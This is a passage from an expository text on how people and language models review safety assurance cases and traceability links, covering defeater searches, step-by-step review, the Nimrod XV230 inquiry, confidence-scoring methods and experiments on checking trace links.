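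Deductive steps have one advantage, which is that a computer can check some of them. In the tool that Chen and colleagues built, engineers write claims as logical formulas, and a program tests whether the subclaims imply the claim above. In industrial case studies, the tool quickly found the kind of subtle problems that people typically miss. A language model suggests how to translate English claims into formulas, and people review the translation. But the capture-the-flag experiments showed that people find it hard to judge what a formula allows.

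### Searching for defeaters

A *defeater* is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to hazards. Engineers search systematically for ways a system could cause harm, and they should search just as systematically for ways an argument could fail. This search is meant to counter *confirmation bias*, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe.

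A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a ward's record of a pump running too fast for ten seconds. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason the support for a claim is too weak, such as all the tests having been done with a full battery. The engineers must answer either kind of defeater by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the pump or the case to deal with it. They may also accept a small remaining doubt if they record that decision.

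The SCSC standard shows how far such a search can go. In its insulin pump example, the case relies on the pump's design document, and the standard considers whether the word processor might have corrupted that document. It answers that nobody has reported such a fault, and that tests of the finished pump would probably reveal any resulting mistake. It also considers whether engineers used the right version of the document and whether patients might alter their pumps.

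Lists of past mistakes can help people think of defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) illustrates several with small drones. For example, someone writing a case might conclude that a drone can receive a signal in the air because it can do so on the ground, or that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. A manufacturer could also ask a separate team to write a *countercase*, an argument that the pump is unsafe, which would need only one strong defeater to succeed.

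Knowing when to stop searching for defeaters is harder. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to report the number of defeaters resolved out of the number found, such as 8 out of 10. Nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved defeater should add. A team that found three easy defeaters, resolved them, and stopped would score 3 out of 3 and look better than a team that searched hard and still had two left to resolve.

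### Reviewing the pump case one step at a time

Holloway and Wasson, who worked at NASA and the aircraft maker Joby Aviation, propose a procedure for reviewing an argument. A single step consists of a conclusion, the premises directly below it, and the reasoning that connects them. The reviewer asks four questions about it:

1. Is the syntax proper? The step needs one conclusion, at least one premise, stated reasoning, clear terms, and references to the right documents.
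2. Are the premises acceptable? Each one must be believable and relevant to the conclusion.
3. Is the reasoning acceptable? It must be relevant and agree with current knowledge, which can change after an accident.
4. Is saying "yes" to the conclusion justified? The reviewer needs to know how much confidence the decision requires, and judge whether the step provides it.

They illustrate the last question with the standards of proof in American courts. Suppose Jeremiah has picked a number from 1 to 20 and we know nothing about his preferences. The claim that the number is less than 12 meets the standard "more likely than not", since 11 of the 20 numbers are below 12, but not "beyond a reasonable doubt". For real arguments, they suggest looking for plausible defeaters. Holloway rejects using probability to measure confidence, so he would not add up numerical doubts as Rushby does.

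To review a whole case, the reviewer *isolates* each step in turn and *interrogates* it with the four questions, meanwhile assuming that any premise with its own supporting argument is true. The reviewer then *integrates* the results. If a step has failed, its conclusion can no longer serve as a premise, so the reviewer reassesses the step above and continues upwards.

The pump case now has seven steps, one for each claim. Suppose the reviewer starts with G2 and assumes that the pump refuses excessive rates, stops if it runs too fast, and rejects the wrong syringes. If all three are true, the risk of an overdose is acceptably low, so the step passes for now. G1 passes in the same way. The steps for G3, G5, G6 and G7 pass because their test reports are sound and cover the right pump.

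The step for G4 fails because its report describes 200 tests of software version 4, but the pump in the case uses version 5. The reference points to the wrong document, which is a syntax fault. The report is also believable but not relevant, since nobody has shown that the two versions stop the pump in the same way. When the reviewer integrates the results, G2 loses one of its three premises and fails, so G1 fails too. The other four steps still hold, so the manufacturer knows which part of the case to repair.

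To find this flaw, a reviewer has to know the software version, which appears only at the top of the case, while the report sits at the bottom. In GSN, a claim's context also applies to everything below it, so a reviewer who examines G4 separately has to take the version number into account. A judge who saw only the claim and the report, as in Ought's film experiment, would have had no reason to object.

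The manufacturer could test version 5, or narrow the top claim to pumps with version 4. It could also argue by substitution, with the side claim that the part of the software that stops the pump has not changed. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a way to think about what the old report is worth without that side claim. They ask how much more likely the evidence *e* would be if the claim *c* were true than if it were false, and describe one measure of this:

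(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Suppose version 5 would have a 98% chance of passing all 200 tests if it stops the pump reliably and a 2% chance if it does not. A perfect result would score (0.98 − 0.02) / (0.98 + 0.02), or 0.96. But if programmers have rewritten the part that stops the pump, version 4's perfect result is just as likely whether the new code works or not, so the old report scores zero, however many tests it contains. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements to numbers, but it is still useful to ask how much more likely a result is if the claim is true than if it is false.

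Holloway and Wasson call their procedure suitable for trial in a case study, and do not claim that anyone has used it in this form on a real project. Their practice exercise, an abstract argument with nine steps, shows that such reviews can go wrong. It too contains a reference to an outdated document. They define this as a syntax fault, but in their worked solution the fictional reviewer passes the syntax and finds the fault only when checking relevance. The solution also shows seven steps passing before integration, while the printed answer is eight.

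## Studies and accident inquiries on assurance cases

Engineers have written assurance cases for decades, but researchers have rarely measured how well people review them. The evidence comes from a few small studies, one company's account of its own practice, and an inquiry into a fatal accident.

### Two reviewers and three real cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for faulty reasoning in real safety cases. They found eight public safety cases and chose three whose arguments an outsider could follow. These covered a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, a store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and air traffic management across all European airspace. Two members of the team read each case independently, noted any reasoning they thought faulty, and then agreed on a final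 list.

| Safety case | Faults noted by reviewer A | Faults noted by reviewer B | Noted by both | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Waste store | 3 (one later withdrawn) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Only 8 of the 45 faults on the final lists appeared in both reviewers' notes. The overlap would have been larger if reviewer A had kept marking a faulty inference that the vertical separation case repeated many times. A stopped after the first few. But the reviewers also found 13 faults of other types in that case, and none of those appeared in both reviewers' notes.

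A method ecologists use to count animals gives a rough estimate of how many faults the two reviewers missed. In the whole-airspace case, A noted half of the eight faults that B noted. If A noticed half of all the faults, there were about 20, and the pair missed about six. The true number may be higher, because both probably noticed the obvious faults. Nobody had an answer key, and a "fault" here means something the two reviewers agreed was one.

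Some faults are easy to recognise once somebody points them out. In the vertical separation case, four premises support the claim that there is enough evidence that the flight crew training design is valid, but three of them state only that somebody has specified parts of the training. One argument in the whole-airspace case divided the sky into regions and left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. Both reviewers caught this omission, which involves the kind of interaction Leveson worries about.

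Greenwell and colleagues assessed the arguments, not the systems, and a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is faulty. Two of the three cases were preliminary. The team turned its findings into a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to check for, and planned controlled trials to test whether the list would help students and engineers recognise bad arguments.

### Whether structure helps the reviewer

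No published trial seems to have compared reviewers who received a structured safety case with reviewers who received the same material without the structure. That comparison would best show whether splitting a safety claim helps reviewers judge it.

*Safety Case Notations* (Holloway, 2008) presents one safety argument in five kinds of text, ranging from ordinary prose to something like a computer program. Holloway remarked that a proper experiment comparing notations would be very difficult and that apparently nobody had done one. Experimenters would have to decide, for example, whether leaving people unconvinced of a true claim is worse than convincing them of a false one. Holloway himself found diagrams hard to use and expected text to prevail eventually.

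Heavner and Holloway (2017), in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, proposed two more formats, a monograph and a table, but did not test either on reviewers. They drew on psychological research suggesting that newcomers to a subject learn more from a fully explicit text, while people who already know the subject may learn more if they have to fill some gaps. They also advised writers to state each assumption only once, because repetition could make an argument seem stronger than it is.

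The closest study to the missing trial comes from intelligence analysis. For *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* (2004), Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues recruited 22 employees of a research company, at least ten of whom had worked as analysts. Each read a short article arguing either that better health care in the United States could also be cheaper or that the Saudi monarchy would fall within ten years. Both articles sounded reasonable but had serious flaws, such as ignoring obvious objections.

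Participants rated the argument's soundness on a five-point scale. They then learned the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, which divides an argument into six parts, including the evidence, the rule that connects it to the claim, and exceptions to that rule. They filled in a template with the parts of their article's argument and rated the argument again. If the structure helped them see flaws, the second ratings should have been worse.

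The health care article's rating got worse by 0.6 points. The Saudi article's rating improved by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The health care result is weak too. It passed a statistical test that looked only for a worse rating, but would have narrowly failed the more usual test for a change in either direction. The study also had no control group, so people may have changed their minds simply because they spent another 44 minutes on the article.

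Cheikes and colleagues had written the Saudi article to fit Toulmin's scheme, so its readers had less to work out. People who found the structuring harder also changed their ratings more. Perhaps the benefit comes from working out a structure rather than from having one. If so, safety reviewers would benefit less, because they usually receive a structure made by someone else.

People also divided the same argument very differently. For the Saudi article, they listed between 1 and 22 items of evidence and between 0 and 9 exceptions. Two engineers writing separate safety cases for the same robot may therefore give their reviewers different sub-questions.

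### Asking how a claim could be wrong

A notation might also affect the people who write a case. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the choice of notation influences the argument's structure. Hobbs later cited the experiment as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias, because the writer sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. This modest claim is about writers and doesn't show how many unsafe systems reviewers accept. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) similarly warns that a bias towards seeking support for a claim can reduce confidence in the conclusion.

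In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, Hobbs (2019) describes the work of his employer, BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system certified for use in cars. The company prepared six assurance cases for the system between 2010 and 2016, and all of them satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, it reversed its questions by asking engineers to search for defeaters, which it then tried to eliminate one by one.

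This uncovered more than 20 problems that the earlier cases had missed. The company fixed some immediately. For those that took longer, it sent the certification body 13 formal requests setting out its plans for dealing with them.

One of the problems concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automatic check when they submit code for review. In earlier years, the company had asked programmers whether they followed the rule. They said they did, and an audit of some randomly chosen reviews supported this. In 2018, the company asked whether they could think of a time when they hadn't. Some replied that when a reviewer asked for changes, programmers didn't always publish new results with the revised code. This had bothered them for some time, but they hadn't had a good opportunity to mention it.

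Both questions concern the same claim, but people can answer the first by thinking of a typical day, while they have to look for a counterexample to answer the second. The capture-the-flag player who imagined a robot that wanted to lose had changed the question in a similar way. At QNX, the new question also made it acceptable to report something that seemed too minor for a formal complaint.

The result is encouraging, but the company had no comparison group. Its engineers were examining a familiar product for at least the seventh time, and another careful look might have found some of the problems anyway. Hobbs says ordinary audits could have found all his examples, although they hadn't. Most of the doubts engineers raised turned out to be unfounded, so the method takes time. Still, it found real problems in a product whose earlier cases had passed every audit, so an auditor's approval is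 weak evidence that a case has no gaps.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire in the air over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, the Nimrod Review, which reported in 2009. Much of its criticism concerned a safety case that the aircraft's engineers had finished about 18 months before the crash.

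BAE Systems had drawn up the case with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* reports that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The case split the question of the aircraft's safety by hazard. Engineers were supposed to identify each hazard, classify its risk and deal with it.

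Hazard H73 was a catastrophic fire involving a duct that carried hot air from the engines. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the Review found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was both, and nobody had assessed it properly. At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems nevertheless gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that the work was complete and ready to sign off.

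The ministry accepted the case with little review or challenge, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The Review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, concluded that a case drawn up with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

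This false pass happened because the people who approved the case treated a missing answer as a good one. The list of hazards was not the cause, since it included the right question, H73, which nobody had answered. Any sensible recombination rule would have stopped the approval, and applying it would only have required counting the hazards marked "Open". These were faults in how people used the method. The belief that the aircraft was safe anyway would have undermined any other method too, since people who think they already know the answer have little reason to check.

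The method may be partly to blame, though. A safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe, and its writer is often the organisation seeking approval. A thick document also looks like evidence of hard work, whatever it contains. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, recall that Britain turned to safety cases partly because a committee in the 1970s found that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, but the Nimrod case suggests that people can also write safety arguments without thinking.

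The Review proposed replacing safety cases with "Risk Cases" rather than abolishing them. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* explains that these would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". In a statement that December, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority (*Nimrod Review*, 2009). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) also defends the method. It argues that engineers can improve their cases substantially without new notations or tools, and that a case has little value when they treat it as paperwork and write it after the fact.

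This defence fits the Nimrod, where the people involved ignored an entry on their own list. But people could excuse any method's failure this way. If companies under ordinary pressure often misuse safety cases, that is a reason to doubt the method, even if it works well when used carefully. We can't learn from one accident how often such misuse happens, or how many accidents other safety cases have prevented.

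### Computing confidence in a whole case

Some researchers rate the evidence for each part of an assurance case and use the ratings to calculate how confident a reviewer should be in the top-level claim. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such methods and found counterexamples for nine, in which the method gave an implausible result. Where they could, they adapted the examples in the original papers, so that defenders of a method could not easily blame a strange choice of inputs. The published examples for the other three methods were not suitable for building counterexamples.

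In one method, a reviewer rates each item of evidence with three numbers that add up to 1, for how far it is sufficient, insufficient or uncertain. Suppose a system has 21 hazards. For each of the first 20, a formal proof that engineers have eliminated the hazard has a sufficiency of 0.80. The last hazard has two weaker items of evidence, which together come to about 0.815. The method gives the whole case a sufficiency of 0.801, the same as a simple average:

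(20 × 0.80 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801

Now suppose the proof for hazard 20 turns out to be bad. Its sufficiency falls to 0.05 and its insufficiency rises to 0.90. The method then gives:

(19 × 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

The result has hardly changed, and the argument still counts as acceptable under this method, because twenty good answers outweigh the bad one. The hospital robot's faulty brakes would be missed in the same way if the other nine of the ten answers were good.

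Graydon and Holloway then described the first 19 hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence about it. With only three hazards, the method no longer behaved like an average, and the sufficiency of the case fell to 0.079, which made the argument unacceptable. An engineer could therefore make an unacceptable argument acceptable by dividing the good parts of the case more finely.

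A second method gave almost no weight to hazards missing from the list. In its original example, a reviewer is 85% confident that the list of hazards is complete, and the method calculates 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. When Graydon and Holloway raised the reviewer's confidence to 99.9%, the result was 90.0%. When they cut it to 0.1%, meaning the reviewer was almost certain that a hazard was missing, the result was still 86.4%.

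A third method split risk into how often a system fails and how severe its failures are. Graydon and Holloway imagined two systems with the same overall mix of frequencies and the same mix of severities. The worst failures were very rare in one system and the most common kind in the other. The method rated both as equally safe because the split had lost the most important information, which was how often the severe failures happened.

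Only one of the 12 methods came with an experiment, in which 31 master's students judged steps of arguments. When they judged the same step twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points on a five-point scale, and the method's answers differed from theirs by about as much. So the method imitated the students fairly well. However, its designers had used the same students' answers to set it up, and the students may have been wrong.

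Defenders can reply that a method with some odd results may still be better on average than unaided judgement. Graydon and Holloway accept this possibility but want experiments or historical studies to establish it. Other researchers have since designed a probabilistic model that gives the values they expected in situations where earlier methods went wrong. This answers particular counterexamples but doesn't show that the numbers predict which systems are safe.

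Hobbs, who helped design one of the 12 methods, makes the more modest claim that numbers let engineers see how much the conclusion depends on each piece of evidence. He also warns that rough guesses such as 60% and 75% can produce a figure with 11 decimal places. After 2018, his company stopped preparing a separate probability model for its own engineers, because the list of doubts served them better.

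A reviewer can also use a confidence calculation to show that a case is too weak, which is safer than using one to declare it strong enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports a calculation for a small part of a case in which every subclaim has to be true. The result suggests that engineers would find it very hard to be confident enough in each subclaim, especially one that depends on future events.

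### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a long case quickly and without fatigue. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on four published assurance cases, for a drug pump, a messaging server and two driving systems. The models reviewed each case against four criteria from the GSN standard, using three kinds of instructions. Each combination was run five times, for a total of 960 reviews.

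After agreeing on guidelines with a colleague, one expert scored every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, useful and coherent it was. Coherent mainly meant free of invented facts. DeepSeek-R1 did best overall when it received step-by-step instructions and an example of a finished review.

| What DeepSeek-R1 checked | Informative | Coherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between claims and evidence | 1.3 | 1.95 | 2.8 |
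| Structural errors | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Clear and complete wording | 1.25 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Whether the support is strong enough | 1.1 | 2.15 | 3.0 |

Its reviews were most useful for finding structural errors, such as two claims with the same label. They were less useful for judging whether the support was strong enough, which is what a safety decision depends on. Instructions mattered a lot. The average score across all criteria was 1.95 with the steps and the example, and 2.92 without them.

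All the models sometimes reported problems that did not exist. For example, the drug pump's case had two claims labelled G3, one with supporting evidence and one without, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked evidence. The models also missed some claims that had no support. These claims are the closest thing in these cases to the Nimrod's "Open" hazards. A simple program could find them by checking the diagram for claims with no supporting links.

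The models also graded each case. Their average grades were similar, but they agreed on individual grades about as often as they would have by chance. A committee that asked four models for a verdict would therefore have received different judgements, just as Greenwell's two reviewers produced different lists.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to check and refine the models' reviews. The four models they tested came out between May 2024 and May 2025, and newer ones are far more capable, so the scores may understate what machine reviewers can do now. A bigger limitation is that the cases had no list of known flaws, so Yu and colleagues could judge whether a review was helpful but couldn't calculate what share of the flaws it had found. Researchers could measure that by planting flaws in sound cases and counting how many each reviewer, human or machine, finds, along with how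 many false alarms each raises.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers record defeaters (doubts about an assurance case) inconsistently and often leave out why they raised or dismissed one. They drew up 16 criteria for a good record and turned them into a card that covers what the doubt is, who raised it and when, where it applies, why it matters, and how the engineers dealt with it.

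For example, a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind might have a card about sudden turbulence at higher altitudes. The card would give the drone's version and the conditions under which engineers should revisit the question. It would also keep the arguments on both sides, so a later reviewer could see why someone had dismissed the doubt.

Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems but have not yet tested whether the cards help reviewers find more flaws or make better decisions. A good record makes a known doubt harder to lose, but someone still has to act on it, as with hazard H73, which was marked "Open" in the Nimrod engineers' records.

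## Experiments and project data on requirements traceability

Counting the Nimrod hazards marked "Open" would have shown that the safety case was unfinished. Trace links, such as those between requirements and tests, allow the same kind of counting across a whole project. Researchers have studied whether links help programmers, whether software with more complete links has fewer defects, and how well people check links that a program suggests.

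### From a hazard to a test

Suppose the maker of the hospital robot keeps this chain for one hazard:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard HZ-2 | The robot runs into a person in a corridor |
| Safety requirement SR-5 | The robot stops before it touches a person in its path |
| Software requirement SW-17 | The software sends the brake command within 0.1 seconds of the scanner reporting an object less than 2 metres away |
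| Code | The function check_path in the braking module |
| Test T-31 | Put a box 1.9 metres ahead of the moving robot, 50 times, and record the delay before the brake command |

A trace link connects each item to the next. An engineer can follow the links down from the hazard to see what the team did about it. A programmer changing check_path can follow them up and learn that the function protects people from collisions. Chains for cars have more levels. Sahar Kokaly explains in a contribution to Antoniol and colleagues that under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, engineers turn hazards into safety goals, then refine the goals through two levels of safety requirements into separate software and hardware requirements. They eventually link each goal to evidence, which also supports the safety case.

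A link records somebody's belief that two items belong together, and the belief may be wrong. If a fully loaded robot needs 2.5 metres to stop, SW-17 isn't strict enough to satisfy SR-5, and the robot would hit people even though the chain is complete and the test passes.

Engineers often collect links in a *traceability matrix*. This is a table with, for example, a row for each requirement, a column for each test, and a mark wherever the two belong together. For the robot's 40 software requirements, the totals might look like this:

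| Subject | Requirements | With at least one test | Without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping for people | 14 | 14 | |
| Stairs and doors | 9 | 8 | SW-22 |
| Locked drawers | 7 | 7 | |
| Deliveries on time | 10 | 9 | SW-36 |
| **Total** | **40** | **38** | **2** |

An engineer looks into the two gaps. SW-22 requires the robot to stop if its stair sensor loses power, and nobody has tested this. SW-36 requires the robot to alert the ward when a delivery is ten minutes late, and somebody tested this but linked the test to an older version of the requirement. The first gap could let the robot fall down the stairs, while the second is only a mistake in the records. They look the same in the matrix, so a person has to investigate both.

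Once the engineer has dealt with them, the score is 40 out of 40. Every requirement on the list now has a test, but the list may still be incomplete. The maker never wrote a requirement about fire alarms, so the matrix has no row where the missing test would show up. If somebody adds that requirement, the score falls to 40 out of 41, even though the maker has just learned something important about the robot. A manager who rewards full coverage may therefore discourage people from looking for new hazards.

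Real matrices often have gaps even for the items on the list. *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) describes an analysis of the trace links that organisations sent to the US Food and Drug Administration when they sought approval for medical devices. All the organisations had tried to follow the agency's guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies. Some links were missing, some were redundant, and some connected items at a level of detail that made the reason for the link very hard to understand. Rempel says that projects rarely plan their links and often add them as an afterthought.

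### Programmers with and without links

In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, Mäder and Egyed (2015) ran a controlled experiment because they knew of no published evaluation of whether traceability was useful. They asked 71 people to redo real maintenance tasks on two existing programs, with trace links for half of the tasks and without them for the other half. Participants sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend more on solving the problem than on programming skill.

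The software company itemis' *Benefits from requirements traceability when maintaining software systems* describes the experiment in more detail. Participants worked on two programs, GanttProject, which schedules projects, and iTrust, which keeps medical records, with four tasks for each. The GanttProject tasks were unedited bug reports, while the iTrust tasks came from differences between older and newer descriptions of what the program should do. People with traceability links saw them in a separate window, and clicking on one opened the right file and highlighted the relevant code. The researchers graded each solution as incorrect, partly correct or fully correct, and accepted any solution that worked, even if the program's own developers had solved the problem differently.

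| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 889 seconds | 678 seconds |
| Correct solutions | 50% | 74% |

People with links were therefore 24% faster. They also produced about 50% more correct solutions, a rise of 24 percentage points. These averages cover 461 completed tasks. The improvement is much larger than any effect in the path-drawing experiment. Even with links, people failed to correctly solve about a quarter of their tasks.

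All but two participants said afterwards that the links had supported them. One wrote that the links had directed attention to the relevant code and saved time on the rest, which may be why the links helped. Others were sometimes confused by a link and wanted a comment explaining it.

The participants received ready-made links, so their times don't include creating them. Links saved 211 seconds per task on average. If a programmer spends an hour creating links for one part of a program, the team needs about 17 similar tasks in that part to recover that hour, though the extra correct solutions may be worth more than the time saved. In *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2021) reviewed 63 studies and found that the main drawback of traceability was the work of creating and maintaining links. Traceability helped most by making changes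 easier to manage. They concluded that the field still needs strong evidence from industry.

Mäder and Egyed's tasks also began with a known problem or a requested change, and nobody had to decide whether iTrust was safe to use with patients. The experiment is good evidence that links help people find the right material, which someone answering a leaf question in a safety review also needs to do. But it didn't test whether links help people make better judgements about a whole system.

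### Links and defects in 24 projects

Rempel and Mäder then looked for a similar benefit in real projects. *The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) describes an early version of this work, and a later summary in the volume by Antoniol and colleagues gives the number of projects as 24. All were medium to large open-source projects. For each software component, the researchers measured how far the existing links would support a particular development activity, and compared this with the component's number of defects.

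For example, suppose a programmer needs links from requirements to code to make changes safely. If 30 of the 40 requirements for a component have these links, the component scores 75% for that activity. The same component could score much lower for an activity that needs links between requirements and tests.

The completeness of the links was significantly related to the defect rate, and Mäder concludes that traceability improves software quality. Neither summary gives the size of the effect. Complete links could go with 5% fewer defects or 50% fewer, and in a large collection of components even a small difference can be statistically significant.

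The study also can't show whether the links prevented the defects, because nobody assigned links to some components and withheld them from others. Careful programmers may keep better links and also write better code. A component with many urgent defects may leave its programmers no time to record links, in which case the defects cause the gaps. But people who record links carefully may also report more of the defects they find, which would hide some of the benefit.

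Mäder and Egyed's experiment makes a causal effect more plausible because it shows one way links could prevent defects, by helping people find the right code and so make fewer mistakes when they change it. In a stronger test, researchers would choose components at random within a project, create links only for those, and count the defects over the following year. For safety, they would also need to record how serious each defect was, because a simple count gives a misspelt label the same weight as a brake that doesn't work.

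### Inspecting a design one requirement at a time

Briand, Falessi and colleagues came closer to testing a safety review in an experiment published in 2014. They linked safety requirements to the parts of a design drawn in SysML, a graphical language for describing systems. These links let them extract a *slice* of the design for each requirement, leaving out irrelevant details but keeping enough context for an inspector to understand the slice.

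The researchers planted faults in a design and divided inspectors into two groups to decide whether it met the safety requirements. Both groups received the design, and one also received the relevant slices. The inspectors with slices made more correct decisions, were unsure less often and needed less effort.

This is some of the best evidence that splitting a safety review can help people. Each requirement gave the inspector a leaf question, and the slice supplied the material for answering it. The researchers designed the slices to preserve context, which the short quotations in Ought's film experiment often lost. The language models that Akhter and colleagues tested also did better when they had separate evidence for each part.

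However, the experiment was about verification. Somebody else had written the requirements, and the inspectors didn't have to decide whether these covered every hazard or whether the whole system was safe enough to use.

The slices also depend on the links. If the link between a requirement and part of the design is missing, the slice may omit that part, and an inspector who reads only the slice has no reason to look for it.

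### People who check a program's links

Creating links by hand is slow and dull. *Improving Traceability Recovery Techniques Through the Study of Tracing Methods* (Kong, 2012) gives the example of a project with 100 high-level requirements and 200 detailed ones, which has 20,000 possible pairs. Programs that compare the wording of the items can find nearly all the true links, but they also suggest many false ones, so for critical software a person has to check the results. For each suggested link, that person answers a very small question, such as whether a particular test belongs to a particular requirement.

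People are bad at checking suggested links between requirements and tests. *Automated Requirements Traceability* (Cuddeback, 2010) studied 33 people who did this. *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing* (Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues, 2011) extended the work to 84 students at two universities. The students all worked on the same small program, which tidied up Java code and had 32 requirements and 17 tests. The researchers had agreed that 23 of the 544 possible requirement-test pairs were true links.

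Each student received a set of suggested links, whose accuracy the researchers had chosen in advance, and could delete links or add new ones. Some students used a software tool and others worked on paper. Precision is again the share of the set that is true, and recall the share of the 23 true links that it contains. The researchers also combined the two into one score, F2, which gives more weight to recall:

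F2 = 5 / (4/recall + 1/precision)

The next table shows the average changes in percentage points. "High" means above 50%.

| Starting precision and recall | Students | Change in precision | Change in recall | Change in F2 | Final F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 10 | +38 | +34 | +36 | 64% |
| Low precision, high recall | 26 | +21 | −11 | +6 | 58% |
| High precision, low recall | 14 | −15 | +24 | +11 | 51% |
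| Both high | 34 | −2 | −7 | −7 | 65% |

Students who received poor sets of links improved them a great deal, but those who received good sets made them worse on average. A couple of mistakes are enough to do this. For example, deleting two true links from a set of 17 true and 5 false ones reduces F2 from 75% to 67%.

Dekhtyar and colleagues say that in the earlier experiments, people with the best sets "almost uniformly" made them less accurate. For the 84 students, they report average changes but not how many students made their sets worse. Among the 34 who started with good sets, the change in F2 had a standard deviation of about 18 points. If the changes roughly followed a bell curve, about two thirds of these students made their sets worse and one third improved them.

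The starting sets made little difference to people's final sets. Final recall and F2 did not differ detectably among the four groups, although final precision did. Cuddeback also noticed that final sets tended to converge on a "hot spot" of similar precision and recall. People seem to have largely replaced the program's choices with their own, which improved poor starting sets and worsened good ones. A good set also has less room for improvement and more true links to lose.

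More effort on checking didn't help either. Fourteen students said they had checked all or nearly all of the suggested links. Their final sets contained 45% of the true links on average, compared with 65% for the students who reported less checking, because they had rejected many correct links. This result is less certain than the main one because the students estimated their own effort, most of the 14 started with a large share of the true links and so had more correct links to reject, and effort was one of 11 factors the researchers examined. Neither confidence nor experience with tracing had a detectable effect, though students vary little in experience.

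None of the 84 students found the exact set of true links, but every true link was found by at least one student. Combining several people's answers might therefore help, but a majority vote would keep some false links, because many people in a later study of the same task accepted the same ones.

The experiment used one small program written by students, and the researchers had prepared the answer key. Participants received extra course credit that didn't depend on the quality of their work. Professionals who knew their own product might do better. But Kong cites several studies in which people often finished with worse links than they had received.

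The programs in these studies compared words, whereas language models can consider what a requirement and a test mean. Better suggestions would make the human check harder to justify. If a model suggests 100 links and 90 are true, a person who catches half of the false links but rejects 10% of the true ones removes five errors and introduces nine. A company that requires a human check should therefore test its checkers on links it already knows to be true or false, to see whether they correct more errors than they add. It should also count the two kinds of error separately, because a false link may only waste an engineer's time, while a missing link can leave engineers unaware that a change affects a requirement.

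### Following the links when a system changes

The studies that Tian and colleagues reviewed most often use links to help people manage changes. Kokaly describes a method for cars that follows links from a changed part of the system to the system's safety case and marks the claims and evidence the change may affect. In the infusion pump case, such a method could have flagged the tests of software version 4 when the manufacturer moved to version 5.

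More detailed links can reduce unnecessary work. If a link records that a safety claim depends only on how quickly a function runs, engineers can rename the function without reviewing the claim. But Kokaly and her collaborators could not automatically find links for newly added parts. Suppose the hospital gives its robot an arm for pressing lift buttons. The arm could hit someone in the face, but a search from the arm finds nothing because no existing link connects it to a hazard.

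Neural networks cause a different problem. If the robot uses one to recognise people, its maker can link the requirement to stop for people to the network, but an engineer who follows the link can't read the network as they would read check_path. Borg, Englund and Durán discuss this problem for self-driving cars in another contribution to the volume by Antoniol and colleagues. They suggest that the link might end at a "safety cage" around the network, a version of the network that people can interpret, or the examples used to train and test it. A link to a million training images would show the engineer what the network was trained on, but the engineer would still have to judge whether it will recognise the next person the robot meets.

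## Split safety arguments for frontier AI

Developers of *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models, have the robot maker's problem on a larger scale. They can't predict what a model will do by reading the billions of numbers inside it, so they base their safety arguments on tests, experience with earlier models and the safeguards around the model. A model that writes code and runs experiments inside a company can also do harm in far more ways than a robot in a corridor.

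### Three splits of one question

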